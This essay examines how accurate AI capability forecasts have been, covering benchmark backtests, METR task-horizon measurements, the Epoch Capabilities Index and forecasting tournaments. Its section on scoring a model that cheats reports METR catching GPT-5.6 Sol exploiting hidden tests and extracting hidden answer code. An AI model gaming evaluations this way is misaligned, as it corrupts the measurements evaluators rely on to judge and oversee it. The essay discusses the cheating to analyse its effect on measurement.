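An early test of AI forecasts measured how far ahead they reached by training compute instead of time. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted the scores of larger language models from those of smaller ones, using eleven model families. When the larger models had used ten times as much training compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection, it was 18 points. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in a combined score, so forecasts of general ability can be fairly accurate even when forecasts for individual tasks are not.

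At a growth rate of fourfold a year, training compute increases tenfold in about 20 months. But Owen's test assumes that the forecaster already knows how much compute the later models will use. It therefore tests projections from a known amount of compute, and leaves out the error that a dated forecast would also contain from predicting compute wrongly.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compares six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score. Each method starts from either the model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predict the score directly from that input. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. Two of these use the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of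 the variation between models. The other two use the *Elo rating* from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one.

If *x* is the date or the logarithm of compute, and *z* is the intermediate measure, a simple two-step method is

*z* = *a* + *bx*, then score = σ(*c* + *dz*),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(*c* + *ad* + *bdx*), which is exactly the kind of curve a direct method would fit. The detour can still help because the forecaster can fit the two steps to different models. Hundreds of models have an Elo rating, for example, but only a few have results on a difficult new benchmark.

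The backtest covered 38 open-weight models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. At each of three cutoffs, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the methods to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the later ones. For frontier models, the most accurate method predicted a principal component from the date, then benchmark scores from that component, with an error of 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. Using Elo in place of the principal component was nearly as accurate. The least accurate method predicted Elo from compute, then benchmark scores from Elo, with an error of 0.197.

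Dates probably work better than compute partly because compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms and training data, which tend to arrive with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about sixfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, since results from the paper's three families of models ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

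Pimpale and colleagues then used the second-best method for their real forecasts. The best method required a principal component calculated from a model's scores on the leaderboard's benchmarks, and those scores were missing for the leading proprietary models. The second-best method used Chatbot Arena ratings, which those models had. They lost little by switching, because with only three cutoffs, the small gap between the two methods was weak evidence that the first was better.

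The change of subject was a bigger step. The ranking came from a leaderboard of questions and short problems, but Pimpale and colleagues applied it to forecasts about *agents*, AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. The forecasts also covered a different group of models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Their two main targets were SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They ran 17 models on both with a simple agent and made two forecasts for each benchmark. The lower forecast assumed a similarly simple agent, and the higher one assumed the best available *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and surrounding software that developers use to improve a model's performance.

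| Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast | Nearest result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, simple agent | 55% | No close match | Probably too low |
| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |

All three results in the table belong to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A community article published on 22 December by Hugging Face (2025) gave the model's 80.9% as the record on SWE-benchVerified. Anthropic's next model scored 80.8% on 5 February, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the record probably stood throughout January. The 76.8% comes from a February leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop for choosing its next step, as relayed in gu-log's *SWE-bench February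 Exam Results Are In* (2026). This setup is the nearest equivalent to the simple agent but is not identical to it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of 39 Cybench challenges on average, with one attempt at each. The simple-agent forecast is harder to score. TakeOverBench reproduces a public leaderboard on which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 55%, the same as the forecast. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, so a simple agent built on Opus 4.5 would probably have beaten the forecast too.

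The number of attempts matters as much as the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the challenges in Anthropic's single-attempt test, but Anthropic elsewhere reported 76.5% with ten attempts. A forecast of 66% would have been too high if scored against the single-attempt result and too low if scored against the ten-attempt result.

The three measurable misses have a root-mean-square of about 16 points, twice the error of the best method in the backtest. The forecasts were still more accurate than a "no change" rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, had scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, and 17.5% on Cybench when Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) introduced the benchmark. Assuming no change from those scores would have missed the best-agent results by 32 points on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on Cybench, while the actual forecasts missed by 6 and 16.

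Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method ignored recent advances in *inference-time computing*, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. The large underestimates fit that warning, since the 76.8% came from a run with a high reasoning setting, but the overestimate does not. They had expected a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate agents on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap nearly closed, to about four points. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* likewise lists Claude Opus 4.5 at between 77.8% and 79% on three sets of agent software. Developers had probably trained the models to do for themselves much of what the surrounding software used to do.

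Their forecasts for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. They expected the best agents to get there around March 2026. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial leaderboard, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, about a month later than forecast. They expected simple agents to get there in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists three models above 96% with a simple agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier than forecast. The benchmark has flawed problems, so scores this close to the top are hard to interpret, but those flaws can't explain a 16-month difference.

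Cybench scores also rose faster than forecast. The forecast's 95% interval for reaching 90% began in April 2026. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every challenge in a subset of 35, according to *Cybench*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results. The subset may be easier, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on it and 82% on a set of 39. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing challenges, it would have scored 87.5% on the full 40, and solving one of them would have raised that to 90%.

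### Backtests of general capability measures

Scores on a single benchmark reach a ceiling within a few years, so researchers have also tested forecasts based on trends in combined measures. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

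They call the September 2024 cutoff the most pessimistic choice in some sense, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models just afterwards. One reason to doubt this is their finding that growth in ability sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecast made that April by extending the earlier rate would have been 0.34 units too low after one year, more than half the average yearly gain of 0.55. By September, the data already included five months of the faster growth.

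Epoch AI later extended the record back to December 2021 and found a similar change. According to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the leading score rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A straight line fitted just before the change would have been about 7 points too low a year later.

A method that reacts quickly to accelerations would have done better in 2024, but it would also react to accelerations that aren't there. Ho and colleagues tested their procedure for detecting accelerations on simulated data, where they knew whether one had occurred. It usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulated records that had none.

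Epoch AI ran a fuller backtest, with a moving cutoff date, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It expanded the fitting window one observation at a time and calculated the forecast error for the next observation and for all observations within the next three, six, nine and 12 months. Epoch AI chose in advance to use six months as the main forecast distance, so that it could not pick the one with the most striking result.

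On the ECI, task horizons and mathematics, the most accurate method overall fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The winning two-line method depends on hindsight, because it fits a separate line to reasoning models, and developers had not yet released any in January 2024, when the test on task horizons begins. Epoch AI mainly wanted to know whether progress accelerated when those models arrived, and the result is good evidence that it did. It is weaker evidence that the two-line method would have been the best choice for someone forecasting at the time.

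The same reasoning models raised all three measures at about the same time, so the three wins are not independent. Any method that allowed for faster growth would have gained on all three. Paleka and colleagues describe a related weakness in forecasting benchmarks. If many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has an even chance of an excellent score, and will top the ranking more often than a forecaster who states honest probabilities.

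Forecasts made in advance avoid most of these problems, but they can't be checked until the outcome is known. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a prediction market that resolves on the scores at the end of December. In March it gave a 29% chance to a record between 170 and 175, and 7% to 185 or more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154. Adding 15 points a year gives about 171 by the end of 2026, which is inside the market's most likely range. A result near 171 would therefore support both the market and the trend line, without showing which method is better.

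### Why a ranking at one year may not hold at ten

A seven-year record contains seven separate one-year periods but only two separate three-year periods. Forecasters also need some data to fit their methods. If they reserve the first three years for that, four one-year periods and one three-year period remain for testing.

| Forecast horizon | Separate periods in seven years | Left after reserving three years |
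|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2 | 1 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |

If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all seven one-year periods less than 2% of the time, so winning all seven would be evidence that a method is better. With two periods, one method will win both by luck half the time, and with one period, there is always a winner.

Starting a new forecast every month gives more results but little more information. The last four years of the record allow 13 monthly start dates for three-year forecasts. Neighbouring forecasts share 35 of their 36 months, and the first and last share 24. An unexpected jump during those 24 months would affect all 13 forecasts. Epoch AI's backtest has the same limitation over shorter forecast periods. Its ECI test runs from June 2024 to April 2026 at the latest, which is too short for two separate one-year periods.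 Its six-month error is an average over every release within six months of the cutoff, so the typical forecast looks closer to three months ahead than six.

The shortage matters partly because the best method at one year may not be the best at ten. Suppose task horizons have been doubling four times a year, compared with twice a year over the long run, which is roughly the difference between METR's rates since 2024 and since 2019. Suppose the fast pace lasts two more years and then returns to the long-run rate. A forecast that extends the recent rate is exactly right for two years, while one that uses the long-run rate is two doublings too low after one year and four too low after two. After four years, both are wrong by four doublings. After ten, the long-run forecast is still four doublings too low, and the recent-rate forecast is 16 too high. Any one-year or two-year test within the fast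 period would therefore favor the recent-rate method, even though its error is four times as large at ten years.

Flexible curves can go wrong even faster. One forecast might be a straight line that adds 15 ECI points a year, and another a curve that starts at the same rate but gains one extra point of yearly growth each year. After six months they differ by about an eighth of a point. No six-month test could separate them, because Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost seven points wide. After ten years they differ by 50 points, compared with a gap of 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models Epoch AI uses to set the scale. Several of the accelerating curves in Epoch AI's backtest did about as well as the winner on individual measures, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate.

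Other fields have enough data to check whether the rankings of forecasting methods change with distance. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of competitions in which experts forecast large collections of business and economic time series. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, and *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) used 3,003. In both, the ranking of methods depended on how far ahead they forecast and on the error measure. Complicated statistical methods didn't generally beat simple ones.

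One of the clearest examples is the *damped trend*, which assumes that growth gradually fades. If the latest growth is *b* a year and each later year keeps a fraction φ of the growth before it, the forecast gain after τ years is

*b*(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ).

With φ = 0.9, the forecast gain after one year is 0.9*b*, 10% less than a straight line gives. After ten years it is 5.9*b* instead of 10*b*. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested a method of this kind on the 1,001 series. It was more accurate than methods that extended the trend in a straight line, and its advantage was largest for long-range forecasts.

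Damping would do poorly in a backtest on AI data from 2024 and 2025, because progress sped up. The competitions suggest that this is a poor reason to rule it out for a ten-year forecast. But they don't show that AI progress will slow, since their data mostly describe businesses and economies, and even their yearly forecasts reached only six years ahead.

The Makridakis forecasting competitions support combining methods when nobody can tell which is best. In the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations. Averaging can be a problem for AI forecasts, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2032 makes any average for that year infinite, however little weight it gets. It is safer to use the median forecast, or to assign each curve a probability and calculate the chance that AI reaches a given level by a given date.

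## Measures that change or run out before a forecast resolves

Any forecast can be tested only if someone can measure the outcome when it comes due. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the task horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of Cotra's distribution was above that level, so within four months the chart could show little more than whether the result had fallen in her bottom fifth.

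In its January note, METR explains that benchmark developers mostly create tasks that AI models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If the developers are right, the benchmark will reach *saturation* in about that time, meaning it can no longer separate stronger systems from weaker ones. A five-year forecast therefore needs either an unusually hard benchmark or a way to continue the record on a new one.

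### The upper end of METR's task set

Of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Luck can therefore have a large effect on results near the top of the range. If a model could do exactly half of all tasks of a given length, and the set had only five tasks of that length, the model would succeed on at least four of them about 19% of the time. Repeating the attempts wouldn't help much, because a model often succeeds every time or fails every time on a given task.

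The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. When METR expanded its set in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. Researchers estimated the rest. METR later checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed, and found that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to have had their lengths overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be in that group. A rough correction for this lowers the task horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

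Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of work. Three successful attempts at each of ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours even if nobody failed, twice as many as METR's contractors spent on the whole original set of tasks.

With so few long tasks, a model's task horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. Under METR's curve, its success rate falls to 50% at 4 · 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness. That is 16 hours if β is 1, 23 hours if β is 0.8 and 40 hours if β is 0.6. If there are hardly any tasks that long, most of the information about β comes from shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, occasionally failed tasks of less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, its estimate of the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could now be steeper.

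METR corrected a related mistake in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% task horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR estimates that task horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a 20% reduction is equivalent to losing about six weeks of progress. That hardly matters for a forecast about 2029, but it could change how a forecast resolves if its threshold is close to the measured value.

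### Scoring a model that cheats

A series can also break because models behave differently on the same tasks. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

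R&D World reports that METR calculated the task horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The lowest figure is slightly below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The highest is well past 167 hours, which would mean AI could already do month-long tasks, three years before METR's central forecast. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

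None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks by permitted means, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the values a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts in the agent software can also affect how often a model cheats, so changing them could change the result.

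### How a new version changes the trend

METR's January 2026 revision changed the software that runs the tests as well as the tasks. To measure the software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's task horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same results with either software. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and random variation, and a fairly small share from the software.

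The new tasks stretched the scale. For the seven systems measured on both versions, the line that Costa fitted is

log₂ *h*(new) = *a* + 1.206 · log₂ *h*(old).

The slope is 1.206, so the new values are further apart than the old ones. A slope of 1 would have meant that the new version multiplied every task horizon by the same factor, moving the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. The two versions roughly agree at one hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 minutes to 60). If we take one hour as the fixed point, the line gives these conversions.

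| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 70 hours | 167 hours |
| 167 hours | 480 hours |

METR's 2029 forecast was for 167 hours on the old version of its tasks. A model at only 70 hours on the old version would reach 167 on the new one, so it would meet the forecast 1.26 doublings earlier. At METR's original pace of 207 days per doubling, the forecast would come true almost nine months sooner just because METR had changed the tasks. Across Costa's 95% confidence interval for the slope, the difference ranges from one month to 14 months.

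The conversion at 167 hours is speculative, because the longest task horizon METR measured on both versions was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That model's horizon rose by only 11% in METR's January table, while the line would predict almost 40%, so the stretching may be weaker among the most capable models. Costa also estimates that with seven systems, a departure from a slope of 1 can be reliably detected only if it is at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems.

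Joining the two versions can make progress appear to accelerate. METR's record since 2019 uses old values for the earliest models and new values for later ones. In this joined record, growth rises from 1.6 doublings a year before GPT-4 to 2.4 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the old tasks alone, it rises only from 1.8 to 2.1, so more than half of the apparent speedup comes from switching versions. The switch also affects which years to fit. With yearly noise of half a doubling, the threshold for discarding the older data is a speedup of 0.4 doublings a year. The speedup is 0.8 in the joined record, which is above the threshold, but 0.3 on the old tasks, which is below it.

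The old version may be wrong about the speedup, because it had even fewer long tasks for measuring recent models. Still, anyone looking for a trend break should first check for one within a single version.

Costa found the link between versions while auditing the public data behind AI forecasts. He had planned to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the data couldn't support that analysis. His audit is a single-author preprint covering 62 systems that he selected, so its percentages apply to that sample rather than to AI models in general.

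Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR task horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but only eight of the 27 closed ones do, and none of those eight came out in 2026. The 26 systems with a task horizon are all closed. According to its update log, METR had measured open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, so part of this gap is probably because Costa used only the newer version. Still, a forecaster who wants to project task horizons from compute has very few public data points, and none for the newest models.

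Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's task-horizon programme. An error in METR's task lengths could affect all 52, so they can't confirm one another as independent measurements would.

METR has since changed its methods again. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of arguments for the model to assess. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, so the result can't be added to a trend line of task horizons. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, it shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. A single trend line through both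 kinds of task would partly depend on how many of each METR had included. Costa's data end in August, so his slope can't be used to convert the November results.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Instead of extending one benchmark, forecasters can connect many, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. To develop the method, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope α:

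score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

On this S-shaped curve, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A has taken only the easy test, Model C has taken only the hard test, and Model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
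| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

Model B scored 88% on the easy test, which gives it an ability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C scored 73% on the hard test, so its ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. C is therefore four units above A, although they have no test in common.

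Without Model B, we could raise or lower the hard test's difficulty and Model C's ability by the same amount and fit the scores equally well. Errors in B's score also affect the estimate for C. If B had scored 12% on the hard test, we would estimate the test's difficulty as 4 and C's ability as 5, although nothing about C had changed. In practice we also have to estimate the slopes, which requires more overlap. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

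The method is least reliable at the top of the scale. If Model C scored 98% on the hard test, its estimated ability would be 6.9, and at 99% it would be 7.6. That one percentage point raises the estimate as much as going from 50% to 67% would, so a few errors in the answer key could noticeably change the result. A perfect score would imply infinite ability. The fitting procedure prevents this by penalizing extreme values, but the penalty then partly determines the estimate.

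New benchmarks have the opposite problem, because almost every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Extending the ability scale into the future assumes that developers will keep building harder tests, that enough models will take both old and new ones, and that a single number will still describe ability well. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models had answered no new questions.

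In late 2025, Ho and colleagues used the scale to forecast three years ahead. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Extending the trend put the best models at about 4.4 units by October 2028, a gain over GPT-5 of about twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They called the forecast naive because it doesn't model what drives the trend. Computing power might grow more slowly, for example, or AI might speed up AI research.

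To make 4.4 units easier to interpret, they converted it to a task horizon of 17 weeks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 30), using the relationship between their scale and METR's original measurements. But they don't say whether these are working weeks. Seventeen weeks are 680 hours at 40 hours a week and 2,856 hours around the clock, which is about two doublings more. Their published formula doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because at 4.4 units it gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks rather than 17. The forecast is therefore easier to score in ability units than in weeks, if Epoch AI keeps the scale consistent.

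### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can lose its backing while forecasts still depend on it, as SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI released it in August 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

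That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that wrote correct code every time could score as low as 84%. It might score higher if its solutions happened to have the form the tests required, or if it had seen the answers.

Forecasters had already set targets above that level. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast two dates for reaching 90%, both after OpenAI's announcement. The scenario *AI 2027* had included a score of 85% for summer 2025. After the release of GPT-5, Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that the best score was only 75% and that the deadline was the end of that month. The forecast missed by its own terms, but a score of 75% leaves 125 problems unsolved, and faulty problems could have been a large share of those.

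Other organisations kept publishing scores after OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, so these forecasts could still resolve. But a forecaster who had taken a score of 90% to mean that AI can fix almost any ordinary software bug could no longer tell from the score whether that was true.

### Writing a target that outlasts its measure

It is easier to settle these problems when writing a forecast than after the result is known. Costa recommends that forecasters specify the target, the benchmark version and how to link it to other versions. They should also specify the model, agent software, tools, scoring method and computing budget. For METR's forecast of month-long tasks, the target might read:

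> By 31 December 2029, METR will report that a publicly available AI model has a 50% task horizon of at least 167 working hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 scale. Results from a later task set count if they are converted to that scale using a line fitted to at least ten models tested on both. Cheating attempts count as failures. A lower bound above 167 hours is sufficient. If METR publishes no suitable result, three named judges will decide whether any model can complete half of a list of month-long software projects that they choose today.

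The conversion is the weakest part. On version 1.1, METR can reliably measure only task horizons below 16 hours, so applying the line at 167 hours is an extrapolation. Using judges avoids that problem but brings in their own opinions, and month-long projects would be expensive to run. A forecaster could avoid the conversion by accepting whatever scale METR uses in 2029, but would then also have to forecast METR's choice of tasks.

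Linking versions also requires old models that still run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Costa suggests retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can keep. Such a panel would show whether the scale had changed, but it would provide little evidence about the top of the scale if its models were weaker than the best closed ones.

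Even with careful wording, some forecasts will never resolve, and ignoring them would bias the record. Benchmarks run out sooner when progress is fast, so the forecasts that drop out will disproportionately be those that were too low, which would make forecasters look less conservative than they were. Scoring partial results reduces this bias. For example, if METR could establish only that the best model at the end of 2026 had a time horizon above 16 hours, Cotra would still get credit for the probability she gave that range, which was somewhat under 80%, although nobody could say whether 20 or 40 hours was closer to the truth.

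## Whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over decades

When a measure may not last until a forecast comes due, we can judge the forecaster instead of the forecast. People who have forecast well over a few years may understand their subject or handle uncertainty better than others, so perhaps their forecasts for 2050 deserve more weight. Charles Dillon, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks this reasoning is to some extent unavoidable, because most people get few independent attempts at a long forecast in a lifetime. Someone could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today, but would have to wait ten years to learn from them, and a single shock such as a pandemic could make many of them wrong at once.

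Inferring accuracy over decades from accuracy over a few years relies on three assumptions. The first is that a good record reflects skill, since among enough forecasters someone will do well by luck. The second is that the skill carries over from one subject to another. A person may know which benchmark scores to expect next year and have no special insight into how a society would respond to AI that could do most jobs. The third is that the same habits work for short and long forecasts. Expecting little change is usually right over a year or two, but a forecaster who has learnt to expect it may do badly over a period long enough for large changes.

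### A tournament with short and long questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to test whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over decades. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that came due within months. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the year 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due, all less than three years after the participants made their forecasts.

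The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
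| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same general improvement in language models produced all four. If we treat them as one surprise, the ratio is only about three.

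Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have been more accurate on the AI questions and less accurate on these. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

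The participants beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat a "no change" rule or a "trend continues" rule. Many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that it beat the "trend continues" rule.

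The success of these baselines makes it harder to justify relying on short-range records. A "no change" rule did at least as well as the individual participants, but nobody would use it to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100.

### What the missing correlation means

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones.

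A correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts shows what accurate forecasters believe, but not whether they are right. Testing whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy would require scoring the forecasts about 2100, which nobody can do yet. Short-range accuracy could strongly predict long-range accuracy even if its correlation with the forecasts themselves were zero. Suppose the correct estimate of some risk is 5%. The best short-range forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, averaging 5%, while half of the worst say 1% and the other half say 9%. Short-range accuracy would then be an excellent guide to who is right, but both groups would have the same average estimate, so the correlation would be zero.

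Noise in the scores could also hide a relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry about AI were 0.3, and real differences in skill accounted for 30% of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions. The expected correlation between scores and worry would then be 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so the study could easily have missed the relationship.

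A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. If the people who expected fast AI progress had also been the most worried about AI, the surprises in the table would have made worried people look more accurate. That would have supported their view of AI progress, but not necessarily their estimate of the danger, which also depends on whether people could control very capable AI. No benchmark question tested that.

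More questions will resolve in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress. It reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

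How far such an underestimate should move the 2050 date depends on its cause. If AI is a year ahead of where the experts thought but progressing at the pace they assumed, the date moves to 2049. If AI is progressing one and a half times as fast as they assumed, the remaining 24 years shrink to 16 and the date moves to 2042. Both causes can produce the same underestimate in a single year.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

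Direct tests over decades are rare because they require precise probabilities recorded a generation ago. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, collected such forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last came due in 2022.

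Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the likelihood of changes to national borders, including secessions, over the same periods. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

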